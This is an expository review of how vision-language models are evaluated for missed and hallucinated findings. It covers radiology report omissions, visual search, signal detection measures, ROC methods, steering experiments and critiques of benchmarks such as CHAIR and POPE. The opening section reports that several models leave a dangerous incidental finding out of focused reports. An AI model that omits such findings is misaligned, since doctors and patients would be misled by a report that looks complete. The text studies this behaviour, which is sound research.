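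The omissions Shin found are real, but they look more like the result of a policy about what to include than a failure to notice. "Inattentional blindness" is therefore a doubtful name for them.

### What an honest reporter owes

The focused request calls for a different judgment from the strict one. A doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule has said what interests them most, but hasn't asked anyone to ignore a collapsed lung. If the report mentions nothing else, they will reasonably assume the scan shows nothing else urgent. Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists are generally expected to report incidental findings, meaning significant ones that were not the reason for the scan. A model that detects the collapsed lung but leaves it out gives the doctor a false impression, even if every sentence it writes is true.

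A doctor who writes "report only the nodule; do not mention anything else" has chosen not to get a complete report, so leaving out other findings doesn't deceive them. The 0% rates under this request are evidence of obedience, not dishonesty. But the report may reach a patient or another doctor who doesn't know about the restriction. At a minimum, an honest reporter should state it, for example by writing "This covers only the nodule, as requested." Whether to break the instruction when someone's life is at risk is more a question of preventing harm than of honesty. Claude Opus 4.8 seems right to break it for a collapsed lung, but doing the same for every harmless cyst would be a nuisance.

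Reporting everything is not the answer either. Many incidental findings need no treatment, and Wu and Wolfe describe a long debate over the worry and unnecessary care that follow from reporting them. A reasonable rule is to include a finding that wasn't asked about if it would probably change what the reader does next. By that rule the rib-counting test says little about honesty, because nobody's decision depends on a yellow star. The focused text test is the one that matters, and there four of the seven models left out the dangerous finding more than 90% of the time. (A second model that checked the narrow reports for omissions recovered the missing findings.)

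### Do models search crowded images as people do?

A model may also leave something out because it failed to find it, even when the question is broad. Psychologists study how people search for things using displays of simple shapes. People spot a red T among black Ts at once, however many there are. If the display mixes black Ts with red Ls, neither color nor shape alone identifies the red T, and each added letter slows the search.

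Older models showed a similar pattern in their accuracy. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found that four models, including GPT-4o, were perfectly accurate when color alone identified the target. When the target was a combination of features, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially with more. They attribute the drop to the models losing track of which color belongs to which shape. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, found the same contrast for GPT-4o when it had to locate a digit. Training it on as few as 100 examples improved its performance considerably.

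Newer models have largely overcome this limit, at least for simple displays. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, showed models displays of up to 32 letters. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. Nearly all the errors were misses.

Wick also counted the word fragments each model produced while reasoning, as a stand-in for the time a person would take. GPT-5.5 produced about five more fragments for each letter added to a mixed display with a target, but almost no more when color alone identified the target. People search longest when there is no target, because they have to rule out every item. Wick reports the opposite pattern in the models, but GPT-5.5 showed it only in the colored displays. When it looked for a black T among black Ls, its reasoning grew about three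 times as much per added letter with no target present, much as a person's search time would. Opus 4.8 hardly reasoned at all on that task and still got every display right, so short reasoning doesn't mean a model searched carelessly.

In another test, though, Opus 4.8 did much worse. When it was shown only vertical bars and asked whether one was tilted, it wrongly said yes in 49 of 100 displays. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same displays but reasoned at much greater length.

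In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared 1,250 people with three small Google models on displays of up to 256 objects. Searches that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. But people took longer over hard displays with no target and usually answered correctly, while the models tended to default to one answer. When the target differed from the other objects only in having no texture, the models missed it about half the time in the largest displays and almost never reported one that wasn't there. With another mix of objects, they tended to answer "present" instead.

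### Do models miss a second target after finding a first?

The evidence so far suggests that vision-language models don't tend to miss a second target after finding the first, but no study described here has tested this properly. Wick asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to count between one and four Ts among up to 32 letters. They gave the exact number 99% and 97% of the time and showed no tendency to undercount. However, a model asked to count has to keep looking after it finds one T, and the targets were identical, which reduces second-target misses in people.

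Each of Shin's text scenarios contained a nodule as well as the dangerous finding, yet the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked an open-ended question. The nodule alone therefore didn't make them omit the dangerous finding. This is weak evidence about images, because reading two findings in a short text is much easier than finding them in a scan. A proper test would copy the radiology experiment by giving a model the same scan with and without an added nodule, asking for a full report each time, and comparing how well it detects the original abnormality.

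## Telling the ability to see from the readiness to say yes

A model that reports cyclists who aren't there might be bad at telling whether a photograph contains one, or it might say yes on weak evidence. Better vision would help with the first problem, and a stricter rule for saying yes would help with the second. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that hallucination can have either cause and that a single accuracy score hides the difference. Signal detection theory, which radiology has used for decades, provides separate measures of the ability to see and the readiness to say yes.

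### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose a reader has to say whether each of many street photographs contains a cyclist. The theory assumes that every photograph gives the reader some amount of evidence, expressed as a single score. Photographs with a cyclist tend to score higher, but one with a distant cyclist behind a parked van may score lower than one with a motorbike and no cyclist. The scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for photographs with a cyclist and one for those without. The reader says yes whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

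In the simplest version, both curves are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their centers. Put the center of the no-cyclist curve at 0, the center of the other at $d'$ and the threshold at $t$. The hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are then

$$H = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad F = \Phi(-t),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The function $z$ reverses $\Phi$, so $z(H) = d' - t$ and $z(F) = -t$. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold:

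$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The criterion $c$ is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, $t - d'/2$, which works out as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A reader with a positive $c$ is conservative and needs evidence above the midpoint to say yes, while a reader with a negative $c$ is liberal and says yes on less. If $d'$ is zero, the curves coincide and the reader is guessing.

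The $d'$ of a model's answers measures only the evidence that reaches those answers. If a probe that reads the same fact from the model's internal states has a much higher $d'$, the model is leaving evidence unused. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this in language models asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not.

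### Two readers who see equally well

Here are two readers of the street photographs:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $z(H)$ | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| $z(F)$ | −0.84 | −1.28 |
| $d'$ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| $c$ | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Accuracy if 50% of photographs contain a cyclist | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy if 10% do | 0.81 | 0.89 |

At prevalence $p$, accuracy is $pH + (1-p)(1-F)$. When cyclists are rare, correct rejections make up most of the total, so B scores higher even though both readers see equally well. At 90% prevalence, the two scores would swap. A reader who always says no would beat both at 10% prevalence, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a $d'$ of zero.

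In 1,000 photographs with 100 cyclists, A finds 90 of them and raises 180 false alarms, while B finds 80 and raises 90. Finding ten more cyclists may be worth 90 more false alarms in a collision warning, but not in sorting holiday pictures. In either use, two thirds of A's yeses and slightly more than half of B's are false, so an unqualified "there is a cyclist" from either reader sounds more certain than it should.

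Real models can differ in the same way. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the moment of contact, such as a shoe leaving a foot, out of some short videos and asked models whether they had seen it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both had a $d'$ of 0.51, but the criterion was −0.70 for Gemini and +0.08 for Qwen. Those values imply that Gemini said yes to about 83% of the moments that were in the video and 67% of those that weren't, compared with 57% and 37% for Qwen. The test used only 20 original videos, so the exact match in $d'$ is partly luck.

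*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses a simpler measure of bias, the share of yes answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. It works there because each question whose answer is yes is paired with one whose answer is no. It can mislead when the correct answer is yes for only 10% of photographs. Reader B says yes to 17% of them and would seem biased toward yes, despite being the conservative reader.

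### Prevalence changes human readers

A reader who only wants to be right as often as possible should become more conservative when targets are rare. With equal bell curves, evidence at a distance $c$ above the midpoint multiplies the odds of a target by $e^{c\,d'}$. The reader should say yes once this outweighs the prior odds, so the best criterion is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

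The criterion that maximizes accuracy is zero at 50% prevalence. At 10% prevalence, with a $d'$ of 2.12, it is 1.03. A reader using that criterion would be right 93% of the time but would miss half the cyclists.

People do shift in this direction. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants in a laboratory search missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. Disease is even rarer in screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000.

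Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than were missed in normal screening. Studies that use half diseased and half normal scans may therefore underestimate how much disease radiologists miss at work.

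*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* attributes the effect to a shift in criterion. Some of the laboratory misses may instead occur because people who press "no" repeatedly start to press it too quickly. Most remedies tested in the laboratory failed, but a burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback seemed to help people who then searched for rare ones.

A model that answers each question in a new conversation can't learn from earlier questions that targets are rare, so its criterion shouldn't drift as a person's does. But it can respond to a prevalence stated in the prompt. When Laubrock told text models how common AI-written texts were, the criterion moved and $d'$ barely changed. An ideal reader told that the rate is 10% instead of 50% would divide its odds that a text is AI-written by nine. The base models adjusted less than this ideal, and most models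 with further training adjusted more. A remark such as "most of these scans are normal" can therefore change a model's hit rate without changing how well it distinguishes normal scans from abnormal ones.

### Ratings and the ROC curve

A set of yes-or-no answers gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. To learn how a reader would do with other thresholds, radiology researchers ask the reader to rate each image, for example from 1 to 100. Counting every rating above 80 as a yes gives one pair of rates, and lowering the threshold to 50 gives another. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The rates for readers A and B are two points on the same curve.

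The area under the curve is the chance that a diseased case gets a higher rating than a normal one, as *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* explains. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For bell curves of equal width, it equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.93 for A and B. The area can also be calculated directly from the ratings, without assuming any shape for the curves, but a rating of 70 must mean roughly the same thing from one image to the next.

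A large area under the ROC curve shows that a reader ranks images well, but not that the reader uses a sensible threshold for saying yes. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance modestly increased the area but didn't significantly change diagnostic accuracy. The researchers collected both a rating and a yes-or-no decision for every case, a practice endorsed in US Food and Drug Administration guidance.

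For an open model, the obvious rating is the probability it gives to "yes" compared with "no". *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that these probabilities were overconfident for "yes". A constant bias toward "yes" would not affect the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the images rank, but anything that changes the ranking could. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined scores computed from a model's internal states to flag invented objects in captions. Three of the methods tended to give later words a higher score even when the object was the same, and two methods, including one of those three, did not respond to the image in many models. Such a score could produce a respectable ROC curve while measuring little about vision.

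When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning has usually decided the answer by the time it writes "yes", so the probability of "yes" is close to 1 however weak the visual evidence was. Researchers could instead ask the same question many times and use the share of yes answers as the rating. For a prose report, they could rank the wording from "definite" through "probable" and "possible" to no mention at all. This ranking assumes that the model's hedges depend on its evidence and not just on a habit of phrasing.

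### Scoring several findings in one image

If a photograph shows a cyclist on the left and the model reports one on the right, scoring by image records a hit, even though the model has missed one cyclist and invented another. Free-response ROC analysis detects both errors because the observer marks any number of places and rates each one, and a matching rule determines which marks count as real targets.

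*Extracolonic Findings* describes two versions of the curve. The first plots the share of targets found against the average number of false marks per image, which has no upper limit. Nobody can count correct rejections, because there is no definite number of places that a reader rightly left unmarked. The second keeps only the highest-rated false mark in each image, so both axes run from 0 to 1. *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging* defines a common summary as the chance that a real lesion, marked or not, has a higher rating than a false mark.

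The method also suits software that draws boxes, and *Development and validation of a deep learning model* applies it to a system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. Applying it to prose takes more work. Suppose a model writes captions for 100 photographs containing 150 cyclists in total. It correctly places 90 of them without a hedge and another 30 with "possibly". It also reports cyclists who aren't there, 10 without a hedge and 30 with one. The model finds 60% of the cyclists with 0.1 false marks per photograph if we count only its unhedged claims, and 80% with 0.4 if we count all of them.

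These numbers depend on the matching rule. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* required the reader's outline to overlap the true one by at least half. Text has no outline, but the rule in *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography* would work for it, since it credited a finding if the type and breast quadrant were both right. Some phrases would still be hard to score. "Opacities in both lungs" could count as one mark or two, and "several nodules" gives neither a number nor a place. Researchers need to decide how to score such phrases before they see the results. They also have to separate claims from other mentions, as the title of *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) suggests, because "no nodule in the right lung" names a nodule without reporting one.

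### Readers and cases as samples

One radiologist's result on one set of scans might not hold for other radiologists or other scans. Even with the same reader, the result depends a good deal on the choice of cases. If reader A's rates came from 50 photographs with a cyclist and 50 without, the 95% range for $d'$ would be about 1.5 to 2.7.

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists read the same scans, often with and without a new tool, to learn whether a difference would hold for new readers and new cases from the same populations. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives a usual size of 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of normal ones. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) names two standard analyses, one by Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz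 and one by Obuchowski and Rockette.

The first of these leaves out one case at a time, and *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* is a recent example of its use. If $A$ is the area under the curve for all $n$ cases and $A_{(i)}$ is the area without case $i$, that case's contribution is

$$Y_i = nA - (n-1)A_{(i)}.$$

An analysis of variance on these contributions then separates the effect of the tool from differences among readers and cases. It treats the readers and cases as random samples, although hospitals rarely choose either at random.

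What counts as a reader is less obvious with models, but running the same model again doesn't add a new one. For a claim about one model, researchers need to sample images and reasonable wordings of the prompt. For a claim about vision-language models in general, they must also sample models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) takes this approach with text, treating seven providers as draws from a larger population. That assumption is generous, since models from different companies learn from much of the same data and may share their mistakes.

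*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated ratings to show why repeated runs are not enough. Five runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93, but the largest source of error was disagreement among the three models about which responses were better. Four prompts were also too few to measure the effect of wording, which had a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

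### Radiologists and five models in an emergency department

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' reports with those of five medical models on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients at a hospital in Seoul. Three thoracic radiologists rated every report without knowing its source. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of the radiologists' reports, 5.3% of those from the commercial model AIRead, and 17 to 43% of those from the four open models.

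Hallucinations appeared in 0.1% of the radiologists' reports, 0.3% of AIRead's and 5 to 17% of the others'. The definition covered only information that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, so an ordinary false finding didn't count.

By these ratings AIRead is the better reader. The counts for individual findings complicate that conclusion. All the patients also had a CT scan on the same day, which served as the standard, and a labeling program extracted the findings from each report. The formulas above turn the published counts for lung opacity, a hazy or solid-looking area in the lung, into $d'$ and $c$:

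| Source of report | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7% | 14.9% | 1.31 | +0.38 |
| AIRead | 77.8% | 29.4% | 1.31 | −0.11 |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% | 17.2% | 0.98 | +0.46 |
| MedVersa | 39.3% | 13.1% | 0.85 | +0.70 |
| MedGemma | 76.7% | 52.5% | 0.67 | −0.39 |
| Lingshu | 16.3% | 10.9% | 0.25 | +1.11 |

AIRead found more of the opacities than the radiologists did, but only because it reported them more readily. MedGemma had almost the same hit rate as AIRead but half its $d'$. For fluid around the lungs, the radiologists and AIRead again had similar $d'$ (1.78 and 1.88), but the radiologists reported it less readily. For an enlarged heart, AIRead had the higher $d'$ (1.88 against 1.32), but only 75 patients had one, so the gap may be due to chance.

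The radiologists' positive criterion doesn't necessarily mean that they doubted what they saw. Their reports had a median length of five words, and the labeling program counts anything unmentioned as absent, so some of the misses were probably findings that the radiologists noticed but didn't think were worth writing down. A CT scan also shows things that no one could see on an X-ray, which lowers every hit rate in the table.

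The study's comparison with people has other weaknesses. Residents wrote most of the earlier reports, and a national doctors' strike increased the workload of the specialists who wrote the later ones. Two senior authors own shares in the company that makes AIRead, and one of them is its chief technical officer, but an author without ties to the company analyzed the data.

### Moving a model's criterion

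The strongest reason to measure $c$ separately would be that it can change while $d'$ stays the same. A different Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tried to change $c$ from inside a vision-language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described post-earthquake photographs of 65 buildings and then labeled each building Green, Yellow or Red (unsafe). It gave Red to 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and to none of the other 28.

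A false-alarm rate of zero has no finite $z$, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total:

$$H = \frac{10 + 0.5}{37 + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{0 + 0.5}{28 + 1}.$$

This gives a $d'$ of 1.52 and a $c$ of +1.35, the profile of a very conservative reader.

Zhou then recorded the model's internal states for photographs of frightening scenes and subtracted the average for neutral ones to get a fear direction. When Zhou added half of this direction to the states at three layers while the model assessed the buildings, hits rose to 28 of 37 and false alarms to 10 of 28. The criterion fell to −0.16 and $d'$ to 1.03. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a direction derived from happy scenes significantly changed the hit rate. When Zhou subtracted the fear direction, the model never answered Red.

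The intervention clearly made the model more ready to answer Red. Whether it also reduced $d'$ is uncertain, because the starting value depends on the model having had no false alarms among 28 buildings. A model with an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would have none among 28 about a quarter of the time. If this model's rate was 5%, its starting $d'$ would have been 1.03, and steering would have moved only the criterion.

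Replacing the model's own descriptions with the correct ones from the dataset raised the hit rate from 27% to 62% and $d'$ to 2.42, so poor descriptions caused many of the original misses. Zhou therefore goes too far in concluding that those misses were not a failure of perception.

Steering the model only while it wrote its descriptions produced 94% of the increase in hits, and steering it only during the final choice produced 6%. The model therefore described the same photographs differently instead of only applying a looser rule to the same descriptions. Even on the type of construction, agreement fell to 27 of 65 cases. A change in $c$ summarizes a pattern of answers but doesn't show which step produced that pattern. For anyone who wants an honest report, a model that lowers its threshold and reports the change is much better than one that starts describing different damage.

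### When the curves have different widths

Zhou also tried lowering the model's probability threshold for a Red label. At 38 Red labels, the same number as under steering, $d'$ was only 0.53, which Zhou takes as evidence that steering preserves discrimination better. The reported figures imply that the model found 25 unsafe buildings with 13 false alarms under the lower threshold, and 28 with 10 under steering. A difference of three buildings in each count is too small to establish which method discriminates better.

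The fall from 1.52 to 0.53 is still a problem for the theory, which predicts that moving a threshold leaves $d'$ unchanged. The small sample may explain some of the fall. Another possible cause is that the two curves differ in width. Images with a target often vary more than images without one, because targets differ in size, distance and how much of them is hidden.

Suppose the no-target curve is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target curve is centered at 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 31%, and the usual formula gives a $d'$ of 1.50. With the threshold at 1.5, the rates are 63% and 7%, and the same formula gives 1.83, so the reader appears to see better just by being more conservative.

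Ratings can show whether the two curves differ in width. If both curves are normal, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for several cut-offs gives a straight line whose slope is the width of the no-target curve divided by the width of the target curve. A slope well below 1 means that a single $d'$ is unreliable and the area under the ROC curve is the safer measure. This check isn't possible with a benchmark that records only yes or no.

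### Comparing criteria between tests

Because $c$ is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, it can change when the images change and the threshold doesn't. If a model's threshold lies midway between curves 2.12 standard deviations apart, $c$ is zero and the false-alarm rate is 14%. If the empty streets are then replaced with streets full of motorcyclists, whose scores center one standard deviation higher, the same threshold gives 48% false alarms, a $d'$ of 1.12 and a $c$ of −0.50. The model seems readier to say yes, although its threshold hasn't changed.

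In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. Seventeen leaned toward yes, and did so more strongly as the pairs became harder. A fixed threshold for saying yes could produce the same pattern if the harder pairs looked more alike overall.

Their $d'$ values are easier to interpret. On randomly paired photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B separated the pairs better than Molmo2-8B ($d'$ of 0.66 against 0.49) but had lower accuracy (55.9% against 57.8%) because of its bias. In the hardest set, where different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different, 17 models had a negative $d'$, meaning that they said yes more often to pairs showing different animals than to pairs showing the same one. A bias toward yes can't cause this, since it raises the rate of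 yes answers for both kinds of pair. The models were evidently judging by general resemblance.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoid a shifting midpoint by calculating the evidence with a fixed rule. Their text-only questions ask whether to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. The rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, and yes is correct whenever the score is above zero. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 answered yes less often than they should have under the rule. A visual version would need targets of known size and contrast, so that researchers could measure how much evidence a model needs before it reports a target.

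These models lean toward no, so not every model defaults to yes. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that simpler vision-language models often answer "false" by default when they must find an object in a crowded scene.

Some apparent caution is only a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues also asked the reversed question, "Is using the tool a mistake?", to which a reluctant model should tend to answer yes. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance, while the other 12 remained reluctant under both wordings. The same check would be easy to run on images. A tester could ask whether the street contains a cyclist, then whether it is free of cyclists, and see whether the two answers are consistent.

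## What object-hallucination benchmarks measure

Researchers who claim to have reduced object hallucination usually cite a score from one of two tests. CHAIR counts objects that a model's captions mention but that aren't in the picture, and POPE asks the model yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture. Papers from 2026 still use both. A better score on either test can come from better vision, from a change in how readily the model says an object is present, or, for CHAIR, from shorter captions.

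### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

Before CHAIR, researchers scored a caption by how closely it matched captions that people had written. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, showed that this could favor a caption with an invented object. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," though there was no bench. On CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity, this caption scored 0.87, while an accurate one without the bench scored 0.54.

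CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

The caption above mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three is not in the image, so the caption's $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3, and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ counts the whole caption as hallucinated.

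A program finds the objects mentioned in a caption by searching for words that refer to the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It uses a list of synonyms to count "player" as "person", and a rule to stop "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the photograph or if a human-written caption mentions it. Using only one of these sources made the hallucination rates too high. With both, 7.4 to 17.7% of captions from 2018 models contained a hallucinated object.

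$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ divides false mentions by everything the model mentioned, whereas a false-alarm rate divides them by everything that was absent. Suppose the photograph contained five of the 80 kinds of object. The caption then named two of the five (a hit rate of 40%) and one of the 75 absent kinds (a false-alarm rate of 1.3%). CHAIR ignores the three misses. Rohrbach and colleagues reasoned that a caption is a summary, so nobody expects it to list everything. But ignoring misses also means that a caption naming no objects can't be marked wrong.

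Longer captions are also more likely to contain an error. If each mention of an object has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error and one with ten has a 40% chance. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, saw the effect of length when they changed the prompt. The model mPLUG-Owl included a false object in 25.4% of captions when asked for a "short caption" and in 76.8% when asked for a "brief description", which led it to write almost three times as much.

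Newer models hallucinate far fewer objects. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* reports that 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 (2023) asserted in its captions were absent from the image, compared with 5.7 to 8.9% for four newer open models.

### POPE: asking yes or no

To avoid the problems with captions, Li and colleagues asked about one object at a time, as in "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs. Three concern objects that are present and three concern objects that are absent. It has three versions, which choose the absent objects differently:

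- **Random:** any absent object.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a laptop.

The main score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

Of the five 2023 models tested on POPE, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to essentially every question, and LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl did so at least 95% of the time. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, had a hit rate of 93 to 94% in every version, but its false-alarm rate rose from 16% with random objects to 45% with adversarial ones. We would expect this rise if the model relied partly on which objects usually appear together.

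The $F_1$ score partly hides the tendency to answer yes that POPE found in vision-language models. A model that always says yes scores 66.7% and one that always says no scores zero, although neither can tell a present object from an absent one.

It also undermines the evidence that POPE is stable. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's $F_1$ had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 points for $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ across four caption prompts. *H-POPE* (2024), which extends the test, describes this stability as proven. But LLaVA's four scores ranged from 66.7% to 68.7%, barely above the score for always answering yes, and a model that always gives the same answer will look stable however researchers word the question.

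There is better evidence that models' answers to POPE's questions reflect what they write in captions. InstructBLIP answered no when asked about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five of them.

### When the labels are wrong

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotators, who sometimes mistook a scooter for a motorcycle or overlooked a person behind glass. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check the labels for all 500 photographs. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

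The label errors favored models that say yes readily. A model that called the scooter a motorcycle had scored a hit, which became a false alarm under the corrected labels. In the random version, false alarms roughly doubled for most models, rising from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B, for example.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and re-ranked 17 open models. From their published counts, we can calculate $d'$ (sensitivity) and $c$ (the criterion for saying yes). The table uses the corrected labels and averages the three versions.

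| Model | Rank by $F_1$, before and after | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 3 → 1 | 95.3% | 5.4% | 3.3 | −0.03 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 2 | 93.4% | 3.9% | 3.3 | +0.13 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 → 10 | 99.0% | 13.9% | 3.4 | −0.62 |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, although it distinguishes present from absent objects about as well as the two models now at the top and differs mainly in answering yes more readily. The new ranking is better than the old one because its labels are better, but it still mixes this sensitivity to whether an object is present with a model's bias toward answering yes or no.

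Even with corrected labels, the test was no longer hard. Many of these models had hit rates and correct-rejection rates above 90%, so a small difference between two of them can depend on a few dozen questions.

### What later benchmarks add

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) also measures misses, the visible objects that a model fails to mention. It labels all the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background objects such as carpets, and measures the share that each model mentions. GPT-4V mentioned 67% and Qwen-VL 49%. A smaller share of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were not in the image (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its responses contained at least one such object (31% against 24%). GPT-4V therefore scores worse on the per-response measure, even though it described more objects and did so more accurately.

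AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions about attributes, such as color and number, and about whether two objects touch. Its overall score is the average of $1 - \mathrm{CHAIR}$ and the $F_1$ for these questions. The score therefore leaves out AMBER's most useful addition, the share of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was designed to detect models that answer without using the image. Human editors altered charts, maps and optical illusions so that the right answer to a question could change. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V did so for 31.4% of questions, and the other 14 models each did so for less than 16%. Random guessing would get two versions right 25% of the time, so most of the models probably gave the same answer regardless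 of the edit. These models are now old, but the design still works because a model that always says yes gets no credit for a question when the right answer changes.

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) returns to free text and uses language models to judge which objects a response implies are present. It reports that better scores on existing tests did not lead to fewer hallucinations in free-form answers, so a model with a higher POPE score may not write more accurate descriptions, despite POPE's agreement with captions.

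### Attributing errors to a cause

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate errors caused by weak perception from errors caused by misleading text. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an unusual object and missing a typical one that they had erased. They ask the model about the unusual object either with no added text or after a false claim that the object isn't there, which ranges in confidence from "I suspect" to "I am certain". A similar series tests whether text can make the model report the erased object. Two further images show the unusual object in close-up, one with its immediate surroundings and one without.

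The benchmark produces two scores. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the percentages of misses on the two close-ups, then

$$\text{PerceptionAbility} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1 + M_2).$$

PriorRobust measures how well the model resists the text. If $A$ is the average miss rate for the present object across the levels of pressure and $B$ is the average false-alarm rate for the absent one, both as fractions and calculated from the area under a curve, then

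$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\right).$$

| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The newer models resist misleading text much better than InstructBLIP does. PerceptionAbility uses only objects that are present, so a model that always says yes would score 100. InstructBLIP scores about the same as GPT-5.2 on it, but this doesn't show that it sees as well. The test would also need close-ups without the object to distinguish better vision from readiness to say yes.

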